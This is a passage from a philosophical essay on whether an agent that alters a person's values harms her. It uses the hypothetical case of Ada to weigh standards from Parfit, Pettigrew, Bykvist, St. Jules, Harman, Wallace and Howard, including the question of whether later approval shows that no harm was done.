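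But people often abandon their values without coming to any harm. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that he wanted above all to be a poet when he was young but has since lost the wish. If his well-being depends equally on the desires he has had throughout his life, the old wish seems to give him a reason to write poems now, which is hard to believe. Pettigrew (2018) describes a similar case in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has recently lost that desire completely and wants to study physics. On the same day, a university offers her a place and some friends ask her to join their band. Judged only by her old values, joining the band would be better for her, although she no longer cares about it.

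Perhaps some desires stop mattering once we no longer have them. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, would enjoy a trip to a theme park now but probably won't at ninety, so he has little reason to pay for one at that age. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, follows Parfit in calling some desires conditional on their own persistence, meaning that we want something only if we will still want it when we get it. Ideals usually aren't conditional in this way. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he has become dishonest by then. Ada's love for her family is presumably also unconditional, which would explain why her original values still matter after the alteration. But Parfit's wish to be a poet was unconditional too, and it no longer seems to give him a reason to become one.

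Suppose a doctor then tries to cure Ada by restoring her old character, her music and her family. The restoration is itself an alteration, and the values she held just before it were the ones that favour stamps. By those values, the doctor takes her from 90 to 30 and harms her by 60 points. So if we always use the values a person held just before the alteration, both what the agent did and the attempt to undo it count as harms. We could say that only her first set of values counts, but we would need a reason to favour it, and Blandine's case suggests that coming first is not enough.

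### The values she would have come to hold

Parfit's wish faded by itself, but an agent removed Ada's. This difference suggests scoring the outcome by what each person would have valued without interference. For Blandine that is physics, because nobody interfered with her, and for Ada it may be music and family. The doctor's cure would then count as a benefit of 50 points, because Ada would still have her old values without either intervention.

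Now suppose that, left alone, Ada would have tired of performing and come to love quiet, orderly work, while staying close to her family. By those later values, her unaltered life might score 80 and her life with the stamps 55. The alteration then harms her by 25 points, which is half the harm measured by her original values.

The difference is greatest for children. Pettigrew mentions R. M. Hare's example of a young boy who wanted to be a train driver. An agent might make a similar wish permanent in a six-year-old and supply him with toy trains for life. This might be the best life possible by the values he had at six, but he has lost nearly everything by the values he would have grown into. Anyone who thinks the agent harmed him can't judge the outcome by his original values alone.

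This standard is also problematic because it has to distinguish interference from ordinary influence. Pettigrew notes that most contemporary liberals accept that everyone's ends come partly from family, friends and the media. Counting all such influence as interference would leave no values free of interference to use, but if none of it counted, an agent might be able to alter Ada slowly, through conversation, without failing the test.

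The values people drift into can also be worse than the ones they have. Suppose Ada would have grown bitter and come to despise her family, but an agent prevents this. The agent has left her with a family she ought to be rid of, judged by the values she would have developed. Most people would say it did her a favour, which is also the right verdict by her original values. Neither standard seems right in every case. We appear to use the values a person would naturally develop when we approve of them, and her original values otherwise.

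### Altered values

The case for scoring the outcome by Ada's altered values is that she is the one who will spend her life with the stamps. Once the agent has changed her tastes, nobody with the old ones is left to enjoy the music. It can also seem disrespectful to tell a contented woman that her life is going badly by standards she no longer holds.

Some changes of mind that seem to support the later values can also be judged good by the original ones. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. He is now glad and can't imagine why anyone would do it. We probably agree that the warnings helped him, but we can judge that by his original values, because he presumably wanted to stay alive and underestimated the danger.

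The main objection to scoring an outcome by the values a person ends up with is that the agent can choose those values. Bykvist raises a related problem. In his example, a philosopher has to choose between a post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he leads. If we score the two lives by the preferences he actually ends up with, the Oxford life is better for him only if he takes the post, so he can't use this standard to choose.

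An agent considering whether to alter Ada would be in the same position. Her values will favour the alteration by 60 points if the agent alters her, and favour being left alone by 50 if it doesn't. She will prefer whatever it did, so her resulting values can't guide its choice. Her later approval might still be evidence about harm, but that is a separate question.

### Scoring each life by the values held in it

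Bykvist's own solution compares how strongly a person would favour each life if she were living it. Ada would give her unaltered life 70 while living it and her altered life 90 while living that, so she gains 20. Her opinion of the life she isn't living doesn't count. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) reaches the same view about what is prudent when our choices will shape our preferences.

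He argues for this by showing that two natural principles conflict:

1. A life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while living it.
2. If she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, it is the better life for her.

In the following case, positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she disfavours it, and zero that she is indifferent.

| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
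|---|---|---|
| If she leads A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads B | 8 | 6 |

She prefers A to B whichever life she leads, so A is better for her by the second principle. But she would be indifferent to A while living A, and would favour B while living B. By the first principle, B is good for her and A is not, so A can't be better than B.

Bykvist gives up the second principle. To show why, he imagines someone who would detest both lives equally if she led the first, rating each at −20, and love both equally if she led the second, rating each at 20. Either way, she is indifferent between them, so if only her comparative preferences mattered, the two lives would be equally good for her, even though she would hate one and love the other. So it seems we can't ignore how someone feels about the life she is living.

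The claim that nothing else matters goes further, and Ada's case tests it. Bykvist's model assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and he says it does not cover conflicts across time or the creation of new desires. Even Ada's altered life includes the years before the agent arrived, when she loved music and held her original values, and the score of 90 leaves those years out.

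He also assumes that the attitudes pass whatever tests of rationality, autonomy and authenticity a desire theorist sets. Someone could accept his rule but deny that Ada's love of stamps passes these tests. Her altered life would then have no score of the required kind. The dispute would be about which values count as her own, a question his rule does not cover.

### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson devised a case that challenges the result of 20. In it, he is married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. He can take a pill that would painlessly replace all these desires with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easier to satisfy, so the pill would raise his total lifetime satisfaction.

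Michael St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, adapts the case so that the pill leaves Arneson obsessively and happily reading about science. Arneson would also have had a happy and fulfilling life without the pill. Unlike a person in Nozick's experience machine, he is not deceived, because he knows exactly what he has given up. He gains more than he loses from the frustration of his old desires. If greater satisfaction over a lifetime is always better for a person, Arneson should take the pill.

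John Rawls objected that this way of thinking turns people into "bare persons", who would take up any new aims and drop any loyalties if they expected that to bring greater overall satisfaction. St. Jules asks whether such a person can really cherish the people he loves, since he would abandon them for anything he expected to bring more satisfaction.

A defender of the pill could say that this confuses how people should think with what is good for them. It may be best for Arneson never to treat Sam as replaceable, because people who think that way are bad at love, even if the pill would improve his life. This defence is coherent, but it implies that Arneson misjudges his own interests when he refuses the pill for Sam's sake. St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for Arneson if he would rather honour his attachments than gain the extra well-being. St. Jules would not object to Arneson taking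 it if he cared more about his overall well-being than about all his attachments together.

One reply St. Jules considers is that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them, so Arneson may be wrong to refuse the pill. St. Jules agrees that people can be misinformed, discount their future attitudes, or neglect some of their feelings. But in those cases they misjudge attitudes that they already have or will have. Arneson will love reading all day only if he takes the pill, so he neglects nobody by refusing it. This seems right about a choice that is still open. It is less helpful once someone has been altered, because the altered Ada exists and we can neglect her.

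Another reply is that manipulating someone against their will is forbidden even when it would benefit them. St. Jules finds it odd to forbid something that would be better for the person, and points out that a rule restricting only your own conduct gives you no reason to stop others from manipulating that person. But his opponents have a better answer than he allows. They could say that the agent wronged Ada while benefiting her, because not every right has to protect someone's well-being. A stranger who sleeps in an empty house, for example, wrongs the owner without making her worse off.

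A third reply is that overriding people's consent tends to have bad consequences and destroys trust. St. Jules accepts this as a practical reason against manipulation, but he denies that the pill would benefit Arneson even if it works, as the case stipulates. He also rejects the objection that the case is too far-fetched to matter. He argues that reprogramming a mind could become possible, most likely with conscious artificial minds, and that our verdict on the pill should affect our wider moral views either way.

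### Preferences that exist anyway

St. Jules proposes a preference-affecting view, which favours satisfying existing preferences but is neutral about creating new ones that will be satisfied. The model is a view in population ethics, which Jan Narveson summed up as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If someone kills a happy person and creates a happier one, many of us think that the new person's happiness does not make up for the death. St. Jules applies the same reasoning within a single life, so that satisfying a new desire cannot make up for the loss of an old attachment.

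For Ada, the simplest version counts the 50 points she loses by her original values and ignores her enjoyment of the stamps. It also deals with Parfit's addictive drug, because the satisfied cravings no longer add up to a benefit, while the addict's wish not to be an addict still counts against the drug.

The versions differ over which preferences count:

- On a presentist version, only preferences that exist now count. Before the alteration these are Ada's love of music and family, but afterwards they are her love of stamps, so the verdict changes as soon as the agent has finished.
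- On a necessitarian version, only preferences that would exist whatever the agent did count. This excludes Ada's love of stamps permanently. It also excludes any agony the agent might cause by giving her a new craving and leaving it unsatisfied, which is hard to accept.
- An asymmetric version counts the frustration of new preferences against an alteration but does not count their satisfaction in its favour. It can condemn both the lost music and the unsatisfied craving.

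The asymmetric version fits Ada's case best, but many of the best things that happen to people involve new preferences. A child who learns to love music gains new desires and then satisfies them. If created satisfactions count for nothing, her love of music is no benefit in itself. In a comment on Pettigrew's essay, St. Jules says that people who change their own preferences through practice usually wanted to change them. That is true of Pettigrew's example of Giang, who values seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, but not of a small child who has no wish to become musical. A defender could appeal to the values of the musical adult the child would have become, but using those values raises the problems described above.

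St. Jules also considers a compromise that gives new satisfactions some credit but requires the net gain to pass a threshold. If the threshold were 30 points, Ada's gain of 20 would not justify the alteration. But an agent that could raise the score of her life with the stamps from 90 to 105 would produce a gain of 35 and could go ahead. St. Jules rejects the compromise because it still imposes too much on people. The compromise also lets a capable agent pass the threshold by making Ada love stamps more.

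### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew takes into account the values a person holds at every time in her life. He treats her as a collection of selves at different times, and thinks her present self makes decisions for all of them, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. Each self has local utilities, which measure how much it values each whole possible life. Pettigrew thinks the person should choose by a weighted average of these, which he calls her global utility.

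In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) considers someone deciding whether to adopt a child. She currently values life without a child at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If she adopts, she will come to love being a parent and value that life at 128. If her present values get three quarters of the weight and her future values one quarter, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Remaining child-free scores 12 under any weights, because her values would not change. With these weights she should adopt, even though she would currently rather not.

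The simplest way to apply weights to Ada is to average the two results from her original and altered values. If her original values have weight *w*, her overall change is

−50*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 − 110*w*.

This is a gain when *w*, the weight on her original values, is less than 6/11 (about 0.55). Above that, it is a loss, and the alteration harmed her.

Pettigrew's own rule gives a different threshold, because it counts only the scores of selves who exist in the life being judged. The stamp collector never exists in Ada's unaltered life, so her low opinion of music doesn't count there and that life scores 70. The altered life contains both selves and scores 20*w* + 90(1 − *w*), which is below 70 when *w* is more than 2/7 (about 0.29). With equal weights, Pettigrew's rule gives a loss of 15, whereas the simple average gives a gain of 5. His rule seems better here because, as Bykvist argued,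 nobody living the unaltered life would hold the values that count against it.

However, both methods leave Ada exposed to an agent that can make her new desires very strong. If her original values have three quarters of the weight, the altered life beats the unaltered one on Pettigrew's rule once her altered self scores it above 220, so an agent could tip the result by making her love stamps that much. Similarly, in the adoption case, with a future score of 128, adoption would still win even if the present self had 96% of the weight. Pettigrew first says it seems illegitimate for a government to nudge this person towards adopting, but on his numbers the nudge passes his own test, so readers who share his first reaction may doubt the test.

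### What could justify a weight?

Pettigrew thinks that a person should normally give all her selves some weight, since she is choosing for all of them. Abhorrent values are an exception, so someone who now finds eating meat morally unacceptable can ignore the self who valued it. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more weight, and so may future selves whom the decision will affect disproportionately. Once she has met her obligations, she can favour the selves she identifies with or divide the weight as equally as possible.

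Equal division gives odd results for alterations. Suppose Ada will live to eighty, each year counts equally, and we treat her as having had her original values from birth until the agent acts. On Pettigrew's rule, the alteration harms her only if she has held those values for more than two sevenths of her life, or about 23 years. An agent could benefit her by altering her values at twenty but not at thirty. The rule therefore protects people least when they are young and have the most life left for an agent to change.

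Pettigrew has the present self of the person choosing set the weights. In his test for nudges, the nudged person's global utilities must favour the nudge both before and after it. Before the alteration, Ada would probably find the stamp collector alien and give her little weight, so she would not approve. Afterwards, she might give her original values only a quarter of the weight. Her altered life would then score 72.5 against 70 for the unaltered one, and she would approve. Since she would not approve at both times, the alteration fails the test, and the agent should have left her alone.

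This is a plausible result about what the agent was permitted to do, but it doesn't settle whether the alteration harmed Ada. To decide that, we have to choose between the weights she would set before the alteration and those she would set after it, which again requires deciding which Ada should judge. Pettigrew compares the chooser to someone acting for a group, who need not ask what weights the other members would assign. This may be enough for a person making her own decision, but it gives an observer no reason to prefer one Ada's weights to the other's.

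### Can the scores be compared?

Every standard that combines Ada's two sets of values assumes that they share a scale. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number expresses the same values in a different unit. Pettigrew compares utilities to temperatures, which we can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but we must not average a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit one.

Suppose the scores for Ada's altered values were in units worth half as much as those for her original values. Converting them to the original unit doesn't change what Ada prefers, but by her altered values, her altered life now scores 45 and her unaltered life 15. She still gains by those values, though now by 30. Bykvist's comparison becomes 45 against 70, so a gain of 20 turns into a loss of 25. On Pettigrew's rule, the altered life can't reach 70 at any weight.

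Bykvist thinks such comparisons are commonplace. We understand the claim that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, even if we disagree about how to explain it. He also points out that some comparisons need very little measurement. If someone would love one life and hate another, the life she would love is better on his view, however we measure the strength of her feelings. This may settle many real cases, but Ada would favour either of her lives while living it, so the verdict in her case depends on how strongly she would favour each.

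Pettigrew discusses one way to fix the scale, the zero-one rule, which assigns 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best under every set of values. If Ada's two lives are the only options, each self gives her own life 1 and the other life 0, and Bykvist's comparison is a tie. But the scores don't reflect changes in how much someone cares. If an agent made Ada nearly indifferent to everything, with only a faint preference for stamps, that preference would count as much as her former love of her family.

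Perhaps the scores can't be compared at all. St. Jules warns that this would also threaten comparisons between different people, and would leave us with no reason to stop an alteration. He quotes Arneson's remark that if a friend swallows the pill by accident, we should on balance be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake. But that conclusion follows only if both sets of values count. Each set alone still ranks Ada's two lives, so incomparability rules out compromises between the sets but not their two opposing rankings.

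### Paul and Sunstein on "as judged by themselves"

The same problem affects a well-known test for public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges, which steer people without removing options, should make those people "better off, as judged by themselves". The test is often easy to apply. For example, a forgetful patient who wants to take his medicine is glad of a text message reminder.

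Sunstein admits that other cases are harder. In one, Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She likes it and has no wish to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with fuller coverage, she would have liked that just as well. Whichever default the policymaker picks, Mary will say that she is better off. Sunstein points out that the test still rules out plans she would dislike, but it doesn't determine which of these two the policymaker should pick.

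In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the test is also indeterminate for transformative experiences, which change the person who has them. People may be happy with their choice either way, so their own judgements do not give a unique answer. The same is true of Ada, who will be glad to have kept her music if the agent leaves her alone and glad of the stamps if it alters her. Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfarist criteria, which are based directly on how well people's lives go, might resolve the indeterminacy, although they acknowledge serious questions about incommensurability.

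Whether appealing to welfare works depends on the theory of well-being. On a desire theory, we would still have to choose between Ada's two sets of values. Hedonism does better because, if we could measure pleasure across both lives, we could say which contains more without asking either Ada to judge the other's life. But a hedonist has to recommend Arneson's pill whenever it brings enough pleasure. An objective standard would also let us rank the two lives, but neither Ada might accept the ranking.

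Hybrid theories of well-being may also face this problem. Bykvist points out that if two lives are equally worthwhile, such a theory may use the person's preferences to break the tie, and we again have to ask which preferences.

Sunstein also suggests looking at what informed, active choosers typically select. This could work well for Mary, because many people compare health plans and their choices are evidence about which plan suits someone like her. It is less useful for Ada, because the result would depend on whom we asked. Most people who love music and their families would presumably refuse the alteration, but they would be judging by values like her original ones. Contented stamp collectors would probably refuse to become musicians.

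Appealing to welfare can therefore settle some of Paul and Sunstein's cases, especially those where one life would be miserable for the person living it. When each life would be good by the values the person would hold while living it, welfare gives a single answer only if we add a standard that does not defer to the person's own judgement. But Thaler and Sunstein adopted their test to make policymakers defer to that judgement.

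## Does being glad afterwards show that no harm was done?

Suppose we ask Ada, a year after the alteration, whether she wishes the agent had left her alone. She remembers the concerts and the family dinners, and she says no. Her answer may not show that the agent did her no harm, even though she has no complaint and knows her present life better than anyone else does.

If being glad that something happened guaranteed that it left you no worse off, then gladness would show that no harm was done. A more modest argument treats gladness only as good evidence of this. Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of inference as a way of making decisions, in which someone predicts that she will be glad she did something and concludes that she should do it. Both inferences move from what a person prefers after an event to a judgement about which course of events would have been better, so a flaw in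 one is likely to affect the other.

### The paper and the cochlear implant

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009), Elizabeth Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She reasons that she should work on the paper because, if she does, she will be glad tomorrow that she did. By "glad" she means preferring what happened, all things considered, to what would have happened otherwise, rather than having a feeling. The reasoning looks excellent, and people reason the same way when choosing between jobs.

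Harman then describes parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. They could give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech and learn to talk. If they don't, he will probably become a happy deaf adult, with friendships, interests and a character that his deafness has shaped. Their deaf friends do not wish they had been cured as babies, because they do not identify with the people they would have become. Stevie's parents will love him as he turns out and be glad they left him deaf, so they conclude that they should not give him the implant.

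Harman thinks this is bad reasoning, partly because she believes deafness deprives a person of more than it offers. Many people dispute that belief, but the argument looks suspicious even without it. It leaves out whether deafness would be better or worse for Stevie and relies only on the claim that deafness would shape who he becomes.

Another of her cases is closer to Ada's. Someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority is thinking of joining the Army Reserves. Service would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and would make her value those traits, so she would be glad she had joined. Harman admits that this may seem like a good argument for joining, but argues that it fails for the same reason as the argument about Stevie.

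The reasoning that implies Stevie's parents should leave him deaf also implies that they should choose the implant. If they do, they will love the hearing child he becomes and be glad that they chose it. Ada, too, would prefer whichever life the agent left her with.

Even if Ada would be glad either way, one outcome could still be worse for her. Harman gives the example of a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby. Whether she conceives now or waits and has a child later, she will love her child and be glad of her choice. But conceiving now would be unreasonable because her life will go so much better if she waits, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

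The strength of the gladness doesn't show that no harm was done either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would find the thought of life without it unbearable. If she didn't, she would be only mildly glad, because people feel less strongly about having been prudent than about someone they love. Yet she should not have the child. By the same reasoning, if an agent made Ada even gladder of her stamps, that would not show that it had harmed her any less.

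### Reflection for Desires

Harman looks for a principle that would make these inferences work, and suggests one she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for it, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or judge what is valuable.

The principle is modelled on one about beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, after reading the forecast, you will reasonably be 90% confident of rain at the weekend, you should arguably be 90% confident already. Your future self knows at least as much as you do, so you can treat her as an expert. This makes sense because beliefs always aim at the truth, and whether it will rain at the weekend does not depend on when you ask. If preferences always aimed at what is best, you could defer to your future preferences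 in the same way.

Someone could keep the principle and still reject the argument about Stevie by calling the parents' later preference unreasonable. On this view, love has warped their judgement, and they ought to wish they had cured him. But Harman thinks the parents could admit that a cure would have been better for Stevie, for them and impersonally, and still reasonably not want to exchange their son for someone with a completely different personality. Likewise, a woman who gave birth at fourteen can admit that waiting would have been wiser without wishing she had never had her child.

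Harman argues that what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, and that whom we love changes over time. When Stevie is a baby, his parents do not yet love the deaf man he might become, so they cannot use that love to justify leaving him deaf. If they do leave him deaf, it will be reasonable for them to be glad later, but that gives them no reason to feel the same way now. Harman concludes that Reflection for Desires is false.

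The teenager's case refutes the principle and does not depend on any view about deafness. But Harman also draws a stronger conclusion, that someone can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way she should care about. The teenager's case cannot support this, because waiting would not have been better for the child she has, who would never have existed if she had waited. That conclusion depends on Stevie's case, and so on the disputed claim that deafness made his life worse. The stronger conclusion matters more for Ada, because we want to know whether someone can reasonably be glad of a change that was worse for her.

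### Two kinds of approval

Harman can easily dismiss approval that she predicts if it would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. She imagines a drug that would distort her perceptions and lead her to make terrible choices that seriously harmed her, while keeping her happy with those choices and glad she took the drug. She also imagines an expedition on which misleading evidence would convince her that she had made an important discovery.

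Stevie's gladness is harder to dismiss because it need not depend on any mistake. He could know exactly what hearing people enjoy and still be glad to be who he is. His friendships and character are real, and he is right to value them. Most people are satisfied with their lives because of similar attachments, so if we treated attachment as a defect, we would have to dismiss nearly everyone's satisfaction. Harman instead accepts that Stevie's gladness is reasonable but denies that it shows which life would have been better for him.

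It is not clear which kind of approval Ada's is. If the agent had convinced her that her family was cruel, her gladness would rest on misleading evidence. But in the original case she has no false beliefs, and the agent changed only what she values. We might distrust her love of stamps because the agent produced it all at once, while Stevie's attachments grew over years. However, after ten years Ada will have friends who collect stamps and habits built around collecting. Her approval will then rest partly on ordinary attachments and be more reasonable than it was in the first week, although what the agent did to her is the same.

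### Affirming a life that rests on a bad event

Harman allows that someone can be glad of a choice and still believe it was a mistake. R. Jay Wallace's book *The View from Here* explains how people come to hold both attitudes. His *Précis of The View from Here* (2016) describes full regret as a preference that something in the past had been otherwise, strong enough that you would change it if you could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, and you cannot fully regret and affirm the same thing.

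Wallace argues that loving someone commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for that person to exist. He calls this the affirmation dynamic. A young mother who loves her child must therefore affirm her decision to conceive, but her inability to regret the decision does not justify it after the fact. Wallace says the same about Bernard Williams's version of Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. Once he succeeds, he cannot regret leaving, because his art gives his life its meaning. Wallace reads Williams as claiming that this justifies the decision in retrospect, which Wallace thinks is a mistake.

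The people we love may exist only because of past atrocities, and Wallace accepts that the affirmation dynamic may commit us to affirming those atrocities too. But nobody would infer from a man's love for his wife that the war in which her grandparents met was not a calamity. If Wallace is right about the dynamic, whether we affirm an event is a very poor guide to whether it was bad.

When we are glad about something, we do not always affirm the conditions that made it possible. *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (Wallace 2016) points out that we can be glad that firefighters rescued people without being glad that there was a fire. Perhaps Ada could likewise be glad of her stamps and take no view on the alteration that made her love them. Wallace grants that someone could coherently treat everything she loves this way, but he doubts that most people do.

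The book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks that Wallace defends the affirmation dynamic surprisingly little, and finds a tension in his account of Gauguin. If Gauguin's treatment of his family still supports an overall judgement against what he did, it should also make regret appropriate again, which leaves it unclear what he should feel. Wallace answers a related worry about ambivalence by saying that Gauguin can be glad overall that he left and still wish that he could have painted without leaving. Even if this reply fails, the reviewer's objection does not help the argument from Ada's approval, because the reviewer also thinks that a past wrong keeps its force however the person who committed it now feels.

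### "You'll be glad I did it"

The agent made Ada's decision for her, unlike the young mother and Gauguin, who made their own. Stevie's parents also decide for someone else, though Harman's argument appeals to how glad the parents will be. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks they should consider Stevie's future attitudes instead. She also asks whether an action is a morally permissible way to treat him, which is a separate question from whether it harms him, since a harmful act can be permissible. But an agent accused of either harming or mistreating Ada might defend itself by saying that she is glad.

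Howard starts from Gerald Dworkin's idea that parents who restrict their children are betting that the children will later see the wisdom of it. A child who hates piano lessons may one day be grateful for them. This approach helps when people disagree about what is best for a child, because it appeals to her own later attitudes. Parents can also predict those attitudes from the testimony of people who have had similar experiences, even if the parents cannot imagine those experiences.

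However, someone can accept a result without endorsing the decision that led to it. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may welcome the money and still think the parent should not have gambled. Similarly, Ada may enjoy her stamps and still think the agent had no right to alter her.

Even full endorsement afterwards is not enough to justify the decision. Howard retells A. J. Liebling's story of an old clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had correctly predicted this gratitude, he would not have been justified in breaking his son's legs.

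John Rawls discusses a psychiatrist whose treatment, such as shock therapy, would replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another. He thinks the patient's later approval has no bearing on whether the treatment is justified. The patient will be glad of the treatment only because the psychiatrist administered it, so using her approval to defend it would be circular. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses this approval too quickly. The patient might acquire values that she can defend with reasons of her own, and every value has some cause, including those children get from their education. If Howard is right, we cannot dismiss Ada's approval simply because the agent caused it.

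Howard proposes comparing the attitudes a person would have under each option. An action is justified if she would reasonably be glad it was done and, had it not been done, would reasonably regret that. The clown's son would be glad either way, but only his gladness at having unbroken legs would be clearly reasonable, so his father should not break them. Stevie would reasonably be glad with or without the implant, so his parents have to decide on other grounds. The same is true of Ada if her love of stamps is reasonable.

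This test prevents an agent from justifying an alteration merely by pointing to the approval it would create. But the agent might get around the test by first making Ada long to be altered, so that she would regret being left alone. The test would rule this out only if her regret counted as unreasonable, so its result depends on what "reasonable" means. Harman also raises a doubt about tests of this kind. If attachment can make people reasonably glad of the worse option, perhaps aversion can make them reasonably regret the better one. She leaves open whether it ever does.

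### Sour grapes

Howard distrusts the clown's gratitude because it may be an adaptive preference, one that a person forms or changes to fit the options she is left with. The usual example is the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He is mistaken about the grapes, but he could have adapted without any mistake by ceasing to want them.

Jon Elster argues in *Sour Grapes* that satisfying desires cannot be all that matters. If it were, changing the fox's desire for the grapes would be just as good as giving him the grapes, but he would have done better with the grapes. Elster also points out that if people could adapt to anything, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we could not use their desires to decide what to do. An agent that can alter values raises the same problem, and it does not need to wait for people to adapt.

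Not all adaptation is suspicious. A preface to *Sour Grapes* (2016) contrasts the fox with Stoics and Buddhists, who may deliberately train themselves to want what the world provides. The fox's desire changes through a process he is unaware of. As Howard explains Elster's view, a preference is adaptive because it forms unconsciously in response to shrinking options, whether or not its object is bad. So the clown's father has reason to question his son's later gladness even if he doesn't think a comical walk is worse than an ordinary one. He is deliberately narrowing his son's options, and the gladness may be hard to distinguish from making the best of things.

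Howard denies that Stevie's parents have to see his future gladness in this way. She says they can reasonably believe that a deaf child who learns to sign will have as wide a range of worthwhile lives open to him as a child with an implant, and that many of the obstacles he meets will come from how other people treat him. She acknowledges that this oversimplifies what disability rights advocates defend. Someone who thinks that deafness narrows a person's options will reach a different conclusion.

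Elster's definition does not cover Ada's case, because the agent left the piano where it was and changed only her desire to play it. If it had broken her hands instead, and she had gradually decided that music was tedious, her new preference would be adaptive. It would be odd to trust her approval more in the original case, where the agent changed her desire more directly. So a person's approval can be suspect even when she has not adapted to a loss of options.

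In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life and bad from that of another. Once she has changed, getting what she now wants may do her more good than getting what she would otherwise have wanted, even if it would have been better for her, before the change, to develop differently. For example, years after the agent breaks Ada's hands, a rare stamp might do her more good than a concert ticket, but before the injury, a future in which she kept playing would have been better for her.

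These two judgements are consistent because one compares what we could give Ada now that she has changed, and the other compares the ways her life could have gone from the start. Her approval is good evidence that the stamp is now better for her than the concert ticket, but people who argue from later approval take it to show that the change did her no harm, which depends on the second comparison. A defender could reply that only her altered values count, but her approval does not justify choosing those values as the standard.

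### Is it disrespectful to discount someone's approval?

Telling people that they are content only because they have adapted can be insulting. Harman mentions *Sound and Fury*, a documentary in which a man tells his mother he has only just realized that she doesn't accept deafness. Some deaf adults believe that anyone who wants to cure deaf babies must think deaf adults are mistaken to be glad of their own lives. Discounting approval can also make a view impossible to challenge. If a disabled person's complaints are treated as evidence that her life is worse, and her contentment only as evidence that she has adapted, nothing she says can count against the view.

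Harman tries to avoid the insult. Elizabeth Barnes has criticized the view that a deaf person's preference for being deaf is adaptive, and Harman agrees that the preference need not be misguided. Harman denies only that it shows deafness to be as good as hearing. She thinks we can value and prefer deaf people as they are while recognizing that an alternative would have been better for them. Wallace similarly says, in a passage quoted in Blumenthal-Barby's *The Impossibility of Regret*, that someone can consistently be glad of her own disability and choose that her children not have it.

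This reply shows that deaf adults are not irrational, but it does not show that their lives are worse. Blumenthal-Barby finds Wallace's distinction useful, but thinks the right choice is less clear for a deaf child than for the young mother. Howard rejects Harman's claim that the disadvantages of deafness outweigh its benefits, and she seems right that the claim needs much more argument. Even if a person's gladness does not show that her life is as good as the alternative, anyone who thinks it is worse still has to give a reason.

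### What later approval can establish

Harman still thinks people's approval can be good evidence. In the case of the paper, the same facts make her glad and make working on it the better choice. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, describes a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it is glad they did and seems to be living a more fulfilling life. Their reports can make it reasonable for you to open it too, even if you have no idea what the experience is like.

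She suggests asking people why they approve. If a mother says her life is better with her child mainly because she couldn't bear to be without him, she is expressing her attachment, and we have reason to doubt the comparison. If she has considered what she gained, what she lost and how her life might otherwise have gone, we should take her judgement more seriously.

We can ask Ada the same question. Suppose she says that performing used to terrify her and that she now sleeps well for the first time in years. We can check this, and if it is true, it would count in favour of the alteration even by her original values. If she says only that nothing is as absorbing as stamps, she is telling us what she now values. Harman's question works less well for Ada than for the mother, because Ada might compare both lives carefully and still judge them by values the agent gave her.

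Ada's approval can also help us decide what we should do for her now. It is evidence that she isn't miserable, and a reason not to restore her old values against her will. It does not show that she consented, since nobody asked her before the alteration.

Medical researchers face a related difficulty when they use questionnaires to measure whether patients regret their decisions. Blumenthal-Barby points out that a patient may have no regrets about a decision and still think it was wrong. So we should ask Ada both whether she would undo the alteration and whether she thinks it made her life better.

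We would probably learn more if Ada were not glad. The agent gave her values that favour the stamps, so we would expect her to approve whether or not it harmed her. If she judged by those values and still wished the agent had left her alone, it could not dismiss her complaint as nostalgia for music.

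## Can people be harmed by changes they never mind or remember?

If Ada's gladness can't settle whether the agent harmed her, we might set aside her attitudes and ask only what happened to her. Nagel's *Death* (1970) gives the classic example in support of this. A brain injury leaves an intelligent man with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, so he has no worries. Most people would call the injury a terrible misfortune, above all for the man himself, although he doesn't mind it.

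Nagel raises an objection to this reaction. The man was in the same condition at three months old, only smaller, and nobody pitied him then. It is also unclear whom we should pity now, since the intelligent adult has gone and the person in front of us needs only a full stomach and a dry nappy to be happy. Nagel replies that we pity the adult who suffered the injury, whereas an ordinary baby in that state has lost nothing. Whether something is a misfortune often depends on a person's history and possibilities, which we can't learn from his present state.

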